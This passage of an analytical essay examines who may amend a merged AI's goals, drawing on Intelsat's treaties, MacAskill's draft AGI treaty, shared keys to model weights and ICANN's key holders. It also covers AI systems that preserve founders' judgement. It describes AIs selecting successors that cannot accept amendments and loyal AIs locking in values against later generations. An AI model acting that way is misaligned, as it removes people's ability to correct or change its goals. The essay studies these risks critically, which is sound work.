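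The constitution covers Claude's general-access models but not some specialised ones, including some that Anthropic supplies to the American military. When the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, it relied on its contract rather than the constitution. In response, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A founder of a merged AI might face the same pressure over its vote, even if its owner stays the same.

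Allison Stanger doubts that companies can solve this by appointing their own overseers. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, and eventually gave it more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board, as Stanger (2026) recounts in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*. Anthropic's trust is stronger than that board because it can replace most of the company's directors, but Stanger's criticism still applies to the shareholders' power to change the trust. She would prefer small AIs run by libraries and other local bodies, under charters that expire after a set time unless the community renews them. This is close to Jefferson's original plan, and Madison's objection has less force because a town can manage for a while without its library's AI.

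American law makes it hard for voters to take over amending an AI's constitution. McMullan and Frazier argue that much of such a document is speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law that dictated its values would probably fail in court. Congress could still make companies publish these documents, forbid models to help with crimes, or refuse to buy models whose values it disliked. If the government owned the company, the constitution would be the government's own speech, and the First Amendment would no longer prevent the government from dictating its values.

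The public has one official representative in these arrangements, Delaware's attorney general. Under state law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". The office can outlast any particular company, but the voters of a state with about a million people choose who holds it. If a merged AI had founders in both America and China, a Chinese founder would have little reason to accept Delaware's choice of who speaks for humanity.

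## Intelsat and the draft treaty for a joint AGI project

Several governments could own an AI together, so that one country's officials wouldn't have to speak for everybody. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for such a project. He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat's founders signed temporary terms in 1964, promised to replace them within a few years, and did so three years late. The UN's members, by contrast, never held the review conference they agreed to in 1955.

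### Temporary terms in 1964

A 1962 US law set up Comsat, a private company, to create a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research group that also published MacAskill's draft, the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. By August 1964, the United States had agreed terms with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

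Intelsat members' votes depended on their expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote. New members would dilute that share, but the agreement capped their combined quotas at 17%, and Forethought puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5%. Comsat cast the American votes and managed the system.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision, according to the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 points, so Europe could delay a launch but couldn't stop one those three supported. The river agreement could similarly end a deadlock by accepting two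 consents instead of three after a year, but any two founders who agreed could then override the third by waiting.

European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position later. The agreement required its governing committee to submit a report by the start of 1969 recommending permanent arrangements, and required the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving it. The target date for the new terms was 1 January 1970. They had to protect members' investments and give every member some say in general policy.

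The temporary terms would continue until the new ones took effect. This avoided the gap that Madison feared, but it gave the United States a reason to delay, because it had more votes under the temporary terms than it could expect under new ones. Forethought reports that American negotiators wanted the temporary terms to last as long as possible.

### The founders reopen the bargain

The conference opened in February 1969, and delegates agreed on a text at its third and last session, in May 1971. Japan and Australia had proposed the compromise it was based on. The new treaty took effect on 12 February 1973.

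| | Temporary terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first | No more than 40% on the board, however much the United States used the system |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a handover that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after consultation with Intelsat |

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows how the founders replaced their 1964 agreement without requiring unanimity. The new treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the states that belonged to Intelsat when the treaty opened for signature, and the approving states had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it was the only state that could block the treaty by itself. Once in force, the new treaty ended the old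 one for every member, including any that preferred the old terms.

The treaty also had an 18-month deadline for taking effect, which it met with eight days to spare. If it had missed the deadline, the United States would have kept its majority.

Forethought suggests two reasons the United States was willing to give up that majority. It had mainly wanted influence over the early choices, especially the choice of a type of satellite that could serve poor countries cheaply, and it had made those choices by 1969. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The strongest member of an AI project might have neither reason to give up a majority. The most important choices might still lie ahead, and if AI widened the American lead, the United States would need its partners less each year.

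### A buyer for Comsat and a new member for China

Intelsat's definitive treaty gave the power to amend it to its current members, so nobody had to trace the founders of 1964 or decide who had succeeded them. Two-thirds of the members could ratify an amendment if they held two-thirds of the investment shares, and 85% could ratify one regardless of their shares. The amendment then bound every member that didn't leave.

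This made changes of membership much easier than at the UN. The Republic of China withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined as a new member in August 1977. Intelsat had no seat reserved for China, so its members didn't have to argue about which government had inherited it. In 1978 the united Vietnam sent a note saying it would keep South Vietnam's membership.

The treaty also let each state choose a "signatory" to invest and vote on its behalf, such as its telephone authority or, for the United States, Comsat. The state could replace its signatory by written notice, provided the new one took over the old one's obligations. Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000, after Congress had lifted limits on who could own its shares. This gave a defence contractor control of the American stake, as SpaceX would have controlled xAI's vote in a merged AI, but the US government could still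 have named a different signatory. Companies that founded a merged AI could copy this arrangement by letting a public body hold each vote and appoint the company that casts it.

By then Intelsat was losing business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and the United States had lost much of its interest in it with the end of the Cold War. In 2001 its members turned it into an ordinary company, which the Luxembourg operator SES bought in 2025. The governments kept a small organisation, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to check that the company kept its promises to the public. The amended treaty, in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Series 2009* (2009), includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation", a promise to keep serving customers in countries that depended on the satellites. The governments could still enforce some of the old purpose but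 had given up control of the satellites, which left them rather like Coburg's towns.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's summary of his proposal and a plain-English treaty text. He calls the proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but it is detailed enough to test. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project.

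| Holder | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Under the draft treaty, members would have votes in proportion to their equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include amendments to the treaty and limits on the AI's constitution, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

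The summary and the treaty text give different rules for major decisions. The treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. The summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Under the treaty text, the United States could combine its 52 votes with 15 from newer members and rewrite the limits on the AI's goals, even if all eight other founders objected. Under the summary's rule, it would need five of them to agree.

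The missing rule would matter most at the start. Before anyone had bought the 23% reserved for later buyers, only 77 votes would exist, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. If the two-thirds requirement applied to existing votes, the United States could amend the treaty alone on the first day. It could also do so later if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 reserved points, since equity held by companies would carry no votes. The draft could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, sold or unsold, but putting the founders' test into the treaty would be a better fix.

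### A founder that vanishes, splits or unites

Neither version has a rule for a founder that breaks up, unites with another state or ceases to exist. If countries with votes hold all the remaining equity, the founders have 67 votes out of 100, barely enough to make a major decision on their own.

| What happens | Founders' votes | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|
| All nine remain | 67 of 100 (67.0%) | Yes |
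| A founder with 1 vote vanishes, and its vote still counts in the total | 66 of 100 (66.0%) | No |
| A founder with 1 vote vanishes, and the total falls | 66 of 99 (66.7%) | Yes, exactly |
| A founder with 2 votes vanishes, and the total falls | 65 of 98 (66.3%) | No |

A single vote can therefore decide whether the founders still control the AI's constitution, and the draft doesn't settle whether that vote stays in the total. The eight smaller founders would have just under two votes each on average, so losing a typical one would leave the rest short under either rule. They would then need at least one newer member to agree with them, which may be a good requirement but not one that anybody would have chosen.

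Under the interim Intelsat agreement, when a member withdrew, the others took over its quota in proportion to their own, which has the same effect as removing that quota from the total. A departing member could also transfer its rights to another state if the committee approved. A state that had ceased to exist couldn't ask for a transfer, but the committee could treat a member as having withdrawn once its payments had stopped for long enough. The others could therefore have taken over a vanished state's quota without notice from it.

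The summary's second test counts founders instead of votes, so it reacts to different events.

| Number of founders | Consents needed | Refusals that block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, after one vanishes or two unite | 6 | 3 |
| Nine | 6 | 4 |
| Ten, after one splits and both parts get a seat | 7 | 4 |

If Australia and New Zealand united, it would take three refusals to block an amendment instead of four. This is unlikely, but Australia's constitution still lists New Zealand among the colonies that could join as states. If Scotland left the United Kingdom and both became founders, it would still take four refusals to block an amendment, but two of them could come from what had been a single founder. Giving both parts a single shared vote, as with the ABM Treaty's four successors, would avoid this.

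South Korea raises a different problem, because it might one day unite with North Korea, which isn't a founder. If lawyers treated the larger Korea as the same state, as they did with West Germany in 1990, it would keep its vote, but the other founders might think they had made their bargain with a different country.

The draft also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. After a coup in one of these countries, its vote could stay in dispute for years, but somebody would control its switch from the first day. If a founding country split, its switch and its data centre could end up in different countries.

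### Nine shares of one secret

MacAskill would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Each founder would hold a part, and decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the finished AI for itself.

Cryptographers can do this by encrypting the weights with one key and dividing the key into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For a threshold of six, cryptographers replace the line with a curve that takes six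 points to determine.

Shares can disappear along with their holders. If each of the nine shares independently has a 0.5% chance per year of being lost without an heir, a given share has a 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of surviving a century.

| Time since the founders divided the key | Chance that at least six shares remain |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 99% |
| 50 years | 88% |
| 100 years | 50% |

The 0.5% rate is an illustration, but it isn't absurd for states. A hundred years ago Korea was a Japanese colony, and Germany has since lost a war, been divided and reunified. A threshold of five would raise the chance after a century to about 75%, but it would also make it easier for a group of founders to take the weights without the others.

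Replacing lost shares helps far more than lowering the threshold. If the founders replaced every lost share within a year, the weights would be locked only if four shares were lost in the same year. On the same assumptions, the chance of this in a century is less than one in 100,000. The true risk would be higher, because a war could destroy several founders' shares at once. Even so, most of the risk in the table comes from founders having no heirs.

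### The death of a key holder

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has had to replace people who hold shares of this kind. When a computer looks up a web address, it can check a chain of digital signatures that ends with a single root key. ICANN keeps the root key in secure devices at two American sites, with an encrypted backup at each. Seven volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups.

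One of them, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, who runs the team responsible for the root key, admitted that they hadn't planned for this in any depth. They had no contact details for his family and found relatives through press interviews. Kaminsky had kept the location of his share secret, as the job required, so his parents didn't know it. After months of probate, they flew to New York, where the bank drilled open his safe-deposit box. The share was still in its sealed bag from 2010.

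Nothing had broken in the meantime. Davies said that four shares were enough to open a backup, and six people still had theirs. But ICANN couldn't issue a new set without bringing all seven holders together, and the pandemic made that impractical. When using a key takes only a majority but replacing a lost share takes every holder, a group can be able to do the first and not the second. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from Davies's team, gives a threshold of five out of seven for one of the keys, which would allow for fewer deaths.

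At the same workshop, Steve Crocker, one of the internet's early engineers, said that a threshold should reflect both the risk that holders conspire and the risk that too many are missing. He had once tried to calculate suitable numbers for a simpler system and found that the protection people might expect would require far more holders than anyone was using. He also suggested that each holder record the share's location in a file that takes several people to open.

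ICANN replaced Kaminsky with David Lawrence at IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 45* (2022). Davies (2022) planned to replace volunteers gradually so that their knowledge wouldn't be lost all at once. Four of the seven recovery posts have changed hands since 2010, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve people in reserve. Anyone directly affiliated with ICANN is ineligible.

The comparison favours ICANN in two ways. Its volunteers look after a key but have no say in what the internet is for, so few people care who replaces them. If a founding state's share also carried a veto over the AI, every other founder would care a great deal. The root key is also replaceable. If the share holders are unavailable, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) calls for generating a new key and publishing it. Founders who lost the key to an AI's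 weights would have to train another AI, and MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Any copies of the old AI already running might carry on with goals that nobody could change.

ICANN has also planned for replacing the root key's operator. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) requires the old operator to hand over its records and, once the successor's systems work, to destroy its old private key. A merged AI would need a similar rule. If a founder's government fled abroad with its share and the new government received a copy, both would hold the same share, and either could use it to help unlock the weights. The other founders could prevent this by issuing a new set of shares whenever a share passed to a new holder.

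### The case for deciding later

MacAskill's draft treaty sets up an interim arrangement. Members must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee can rule on whether AGI has arrived, but the 2045 deadline applies even if the committee never agrees.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the first terms should be temporary. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. Nobody knows how to design a world government well, and people would do better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Temporary terms are also quicker to agree on, as Intelsat's founders found, because negotiators can postpone the issues that divide them.

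The same argument is a reason to doubt that the terms would stay temporary. By default, the project's board would make the final decision on changes to the AI's constitution. If the board were also the most powerful body on Earth five years later, no outside power could make it renegotiate the terms. By contrast, the United States gave up its Intelsat majority when its partners could still build their own satellites.

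### The case for a binding deal now

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Similarly, homeowners have to buy insurance before lightning strikes, because no company will insure against damage that has already happened.

In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining complete dominance through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each country values resources logarithmically, going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, so a guaranteed 100 units is as good as the gamble. An equal split would give each country 5,000.

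If the United States learns that its chance of winning is 90%, the gamble is worth 10,000⁰·⁹, or about 4,000 units, and the United States would still accept half, or 5,000. At 95%, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units, and the United States would refuse. Once it is certain to win, China has nothing to offer. If the two countries wait until five years after AGI to divide resources, one of them may no longer need a deal by then. They might also race for a stronger position before the talks, and the temporary agreement could collapse early.

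The example assumes that both countries agree about the odds and value each extra unit much less than the last. A government that valued total victory for its own sake might prefer the gamble. Someone would also have to enforce the deal against a winner who regretted it. One of Forethought's suggestions is a jointly built AI that would do this with an impartial military force.

Forethought worries most that people would bind themselves to early deals before they understood what they were giving away. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought considers a cap on how much anyone could commit, and a clause that would void a deal if a later AI model judged it badly conceived. Such a clause would give an AI that doesn't exist yet a power close to amendment, and the parties would still have to agree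 on who chooses the model.

The two arguments conflict less if the founders treat weights and votes separately. They could fix each founder's minimum share of the benefits early, while they all still fear losing, and leave the AI's other goals and the voting rules open. The uncertainty that makes early deals possible is mostly about who gets how much. Waiting is more useful for questions nobody can answer yet, such as what an AI should do for animals or other AIs.

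### Who comes to the second negotiation

A founder that accepts poor temporary terms gets part of the benefit later, through a seat at the talks on the definitive terms. European governments got that benefit in 1971. If a founder of the AGI project broke up in the fourth year after AGI, its people would have lived under the terms that favoured the United States and then missed the chance to improve them. Temporary terms therefore make rules of succession more urgent, even if everyone expects the terms to last only a few years.

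The Intelsat agreement of 1964 specified who would call the conference on new terms, when, and what those terms had to include. MacAskill's draft sets only the deadline, not who negotiates, what majority they need, or what happens if they fail. Under Intelsat's rule, the current members would decide, so countries that joined late would have a say, but the successor states of a founder that no longer exists would not unless they had also joined. The draft could entitle those successors to a seat, much as Germany's Unification Treaty gave East Germany's rights to states that didn't exist yet.

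It also needs a fallback that doesn't reward the strongest member for stalling. If the members missed the deadline, the American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40%, the limit the United States accepted in 1973. The United States would then have a reason to finish the talks, but the other founders would have a reason to let them fail. A cap between 40% and what the other founders could reasonably expect from a negotiated deal would give both sides something to lose if the talks failed.

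The draft also does not provide for another review after the definitive arrangements. If AGI arrived in 2030, the members would have to settle those arrangements by 2035, when nearly every adult alive in 2030 would still be living. Five years would give the founders time to learn from experience, but it would hardly change who decides. Nobody would be required to consult people born in 2036 at any later date.

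## AI systems that preserve the founders' judgement

Founders could also require people born in 2036 to consult them, even after the founders had died. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how an institution might keep following its founders' values for millions of years. It assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper argues that this would be feasible, but says much less about whether anyone would choose it.

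### Keeping a judge in storage

When a question arises that the drafters of a written agreement never considered, judges have to guess what the drafters would have wanted, as Pennsylvania's judges did with Stephen Girard. If an AI preserved the founders' judgement, people could ask it instead. The AI might be an emulation, a computer model of one person's brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does, or a new AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When the salmon left the river, the city could ask the AI that preserved the judgement of the charity's trustees whether they had cared about that species or about the river's health.

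Error correction would protect the file. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost.

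But the AI that runs the dam has to keep learning, and learning might change its values even if every digit is correct. In a hard case, the institution would therefore start an unused copy of the judge, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. The order in which it heard the arguments might affect its answer, so several copies would hear them in different orders and compare conclusions. Copies that knew less would also check those that knew more. If a fresh copy heard a fair summary of another's reasoning and was sure the reasoning broke a rule, the institution could treat that as a sign that the other copy had drifted.

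If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option that nobody thought ideal, and keep its AIs away from whatever argument had caused the disagreement. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy and technology altogether, so that no unforeseen case arose.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares using AI to preserve the founders' judgement to summoning "the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" to interpret the US Constitution instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. His summary of the essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that their views would be decisive. He thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could create a merged AI with its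 founders' judgement built in, by designing AIs around a compromise and giving them the military power to enforce it.

They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep those goals stable. However, they think the founders would need to solve only an easier version of that problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could run slow and expensive checks.

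### Which Madison to ask

Madison and Hamilton would be difficult to consult together, because they disagreed about what the Constitution meant within four years of writing it. In 1791 Hamilton wanted a national bank, and Madison told Congress that the Constitution gave it no power to create one. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a second bank. By then he thought that long acceptance of the first bank by Congress, presidents, courts and the public had settled the question.

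A copy of Madison from 1791 would have to rule on the second bank without having lived through the 25 years in between. People could tell it what had happened, but the institution would have to decide whether any change of mind was a reasonable response to new facts or the kind of drift the system was built to prevent. The founders would also have to choose which version of themselves to keep, and the stored copy might still hold a view that its founder later regretted.

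Summoning both men would also raise again the question of how many must agree. If the river's three founders each left a copy, the copies might disagree about a clause the founders had left vague because they couldn't agree on it. Someone would have to decide whether two out of three were enough.

### No vacancy and no release

An AI system that preserves the founders' judgement would remove most of the succession problem. The charity could go bankrupt, split into four or sell itself to the water company, and the same system would still make decisions on its behalf. A new owner couldn't change those decisions by replacing the trustees.

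An AI that preserved the founders' judgement could also make promises between states more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what they call the type shift problem. A government's aims can change when new officials take over, or when the same officials gain more power, so a sincere promise today may be a poor guide to its later conduct. An AI whose judgement never changed would solve this problem if it actually controlled what the government did.

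An AI that preserves the founders' judgement would make the dead-hand problem worse in most respects. It does weaken Turgot's complaint that founders can't foresee what society will need, because people can tell the AI what has changed. But the farmers downstream deny that the founders have any authority over them, and knowing more would not give the founders that authority.

Later generations have also benefited from being unable to ask founders what they wanted. In 1968 a judge could suppose that Girard would have approved of opening his school to everyone, whereas an AI that preserved Girard's judgement might have said no every time it was asked. The UN's members could read new powers into the Charter partly because nobody who drafted it in San Francisco had the final say on its meaning.

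If the institution also used loyal AIs for every essential task, later generations could not free themselves by refusing to cooperate.

### Founder, heir or evidence

Whether a stored copy should vote depends on what it is.

| If the copy counts as | Its vote | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | It keeps the founder's vote | Ten copies have ten equal claims to be the founder |
| An heir | It has whatever vote the agreement gives it | People have to know when they may replace it |
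| Evidence of the founder's wishes | None | The living may ignore what it tells them |

The first view treats a copy as a continuation of the founder, which is hard to defend once there is more than one copy. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each seeks its own happiness. The founder may also still be alive. If she wants to amend the goals and her copy from ten years ago refuses, it would be strange to count the copy's vote instead of hers.

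The first view is even less plausible when a founder is a company or a state, because nobody can scan an organisation. The water company's chief executive could be copied, but she voted because she held an office and would have lost the vote when she left the job. Her copy could have a vote only if the agreement appointed it.

The scheme also poses a moral problem because it relies on resetting the judge after use. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical concerns. The more a copy resembles the founder, the harder it is to justify switching it off after each ruling. But a copy so unlike a person that switching it off raises no concern has little claim to be the founder.

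The second view treats the copy as an heir, which is workable if the founders expressly appoint it in advance and give it one vote however many copies are running. Like a trustee, it should have duties that others can enforce, and its appointment should end unless living people renew it. If the founders made no express appointment, the safest default is the third view, which treats the copy as a source to consult. Lawyers already read the *Federalist* essays that Madison and Hamilton wrote in defence of the Constitution. A stored copy of Hamilton would be more useful than the essays because people could question it before deciding for themselves.

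### Whether a successor AI inherits the amendment rule

The founders' agreement may also have to survive the replacement of the AI. *AGI and Lock-in* describes existing AIs testing any system that might replace them. If the new system is more capable than its testers, several of them might examine each of its decisions, in the hope that together they could understand the ones no single tester could.

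Whether the amendment rule survives depends on what the AIs test their successors for. Suppose the river AI checks only whether its successor will produce power, prevent floods and protect salmon as well as it does. A successor that cannot accept amendments would pass, and the amendment rule would disappear without any founder having voted to remove it. Such a successor might even score higher, because nobody could later tell it to stop protecting the salmon.

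A "successors and assigns" clause wouldn't prevent this, because the new AI isn't taking over from a founder. The agreement would have to include the amendment rule in every test and forbid the founders from switching on a system that failed it. The people who hold amendment authority may decide to change the rule, so a successor need not keep it forever, but the old AI should not make that decision for them by choosing its replacement.

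### If nobody dies

Jefferson based his 19-year interval on how quickly adults died. If people stopped dying of old age, the interval could last for centuries, and if they never died, it would never end.

Newcomers could still become a majority. If the adults in Jefferson's imagined society stopped dying and the same number of people kept coming of age each year, newcomers would outnumber the original adults after about 33 years. But people who live for centuries may have fewer children, or have them much later, and a majority can do little if each founder holds a veto.

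MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values and power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the party leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. He also expects people to gain much more control over their own beliefs and desires. A founder could then give himself a preference that nothing could change, along with the wish to keep it. Founders might do this to improve their bargaining position, since the others would have no reason to keep negotiating with someone who could not give way.

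### Making a new majority

Copying creates the opposite problem, because it could produce a new generation within hours. Suppose two countries share an AI and give each citizen one vote. One has 300 million citizens, and the other has 100 million digital citizens. If the second country can double its population every six hours, it will have 400 million citizens after twelve hours, enough to outvote the first and control the AI. Under Jefferson's rule that the living majority should govern, power would go to whoever could run the most copies.

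In the Forethought note *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose giving larger countries more votes, then keeping each country's number of votes fixed. Under one person, one vote, a country could take over by growing its population faster than the others, either by adding digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but each of about 100 smaller countries would then have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

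They concede that these votes could become very disproportionate. Suppose one country has 300 million people and 60% of the votes, and another has 200 million people and 40%, so everyone starts with an equal share. If the second country grows to 3 billion while the first stays the same, each citizen of the first will have 15 times as much voting power as each citizen of the second. Britain had a similar problem before 1832, when Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, elected two members of Parliament and Manchester had none of its own.

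Votes could instead follow population slowly. If a country's share could grow by no more than a tenth each decade, the second country's could rise from 40% to at most 44% in the first decade, however many people it created. Copies could also share one vote with their original, as the Soviet Union's successors might have shared one under the ABM Treaty. Sharing a vote would be harder to justify once the copies had led separate lives for a century.

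In the same note, MacAskill and Hadshar observe that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, so neither a group of democracies nor a worldwide democracy would represent them. They take this as a reason to think that including every country would achieve less than it seems to. It is at least as good a reason to appoint someone to speak for later generations under either arrangement.

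### Descendants made to agree

A new generation acts as a check on the old one partly because parents can't decide what their children will think. MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to do the same for human children. A dictator would not need to watch a population designed this way, because its members would sincerely support him.

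Preserving the founders' judgement in later AI systems is a problem for any rule that requires each generation to renew a merged AI's goals. Suppose 101 voters decide whether a goal is a mistake, and each has a 60% chance of judging correctly. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter, if they are designed to think exactly alike. A later vote in favour of the founders' goals would then be very little evidence that those goals were good.

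Parents, schools and governments already influence what children believe, so designing a being's beliefs differs only in degree. Restricting the makers would be fairer than denying votes to designed beings, which would punish the beings for what their makers did. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new minds that learn with only a light "thumb on the scales". An agreement could forbid founders to create voters with built-in views about the agreement, although violations would be hard to prove.

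### How much turnover matters

These worries assume that societies change because their leaders die. The economist Bryan Caplan made a strong version of this claim on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

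Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that he had used databases of political leaders to estimate how age changes a ruler's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, he estimated that the average dictator, who ruled for about 12 years, would have stayed for only four more. He said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, because the ambitious people around them overthrow most of them. Caplan, by contrast, had put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%.

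The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an average can hide a few extreme cases. If 2% of dictators ruled for 200 extra years and the rest gained nothing, the average would also rise by four years. Stalin and Mao both kept power until they died, so ageing mattered most for rulers like them. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that the successions after them brought in more reform-minded leaders, but two countries are too few to show what usually happens.

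The past may also be a poor guide to how much ageing matters now. According to Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible explanations include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power.

Sandberg's estimate is least reassuring about stored founders. The dictators in his estimate fell because they needed generals and ministers who wanted to replace them. A stored founder acting as judge and served by loyal AIs would have no such rivals. Sandberg was more worried about places like universities, where a professor who never aged might keep a post forever, and he suggested term limits. Founders could set term limits for their stored copies too, but someone would need the power to enforce them.

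In Caplan's account, change also had causes other than death. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises him as saying that new leaders relaxed their regimes partly because they knew that people in freer countries were better off. In a separate Econlib post, Caplan answered the argument that society needs old people to die so that they stop obstructing progress. He wrote that if an ageing chief executive won't give younger people a chance, they can start a competing firm. Neither the comparison with freer countries nor the option of starting a competitor would be available if all the great powers shared one AI and banned rivals, as under MacAskill's draft treaty.

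### Acting on what people would want

The founders could avoid storing anyone's present opinions by adopting the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has followed his request without giving him what he wanted.

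For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict how people's wishes would develop and look for strong agreement among them. A firm, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Stopping something would take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call its programmers or shut down safely.

The plan starts from the wishes of "those billions now in existence", and the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. The dead are not in that group, so a dead founder's wishes would count only as far as living people wanted to respect them, which is close to Jefferson's view. People not yet born are also excluded. The AI would look ahead for things that people would later regret, but it would start from the first generation's values. Yudkowsky accepted this, arguing that some key decisions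 rightly belong to people alive now, who would themselves become the minds that reconsider them.

Yudkowsky meant the method only as a starting point. The AI would work out what people wanted to replace the method with, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. On the SL4 mailing list, he explained that the collective volition would itself determine what the AI's code should be, rather than being an external goal the AI tried to satisfy. A prediction about humanity would therefore determine any amendments, with no role for founders or thresholds.

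Two days after drafting his rules of agreement, he decided that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite them completely. Otherwise, he wrote, "it's almost impossible to get rid of compromise" if people have to compromise on how to do it. Founders of a merged AI who require unanimity for every amendment have the same problem, since they can drop the requirement only by a unanimous vote.

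One reply, defended in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, is that the AI should start from a smaller group rather than from everyone. Such a group might agree more easily, but somebody has to choose its members, and whoever chooses them gets much of the power that Yudkowsky wanted to deny the programmers. He admitted that the programmers would have some of this power anyway, because different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different final ones.

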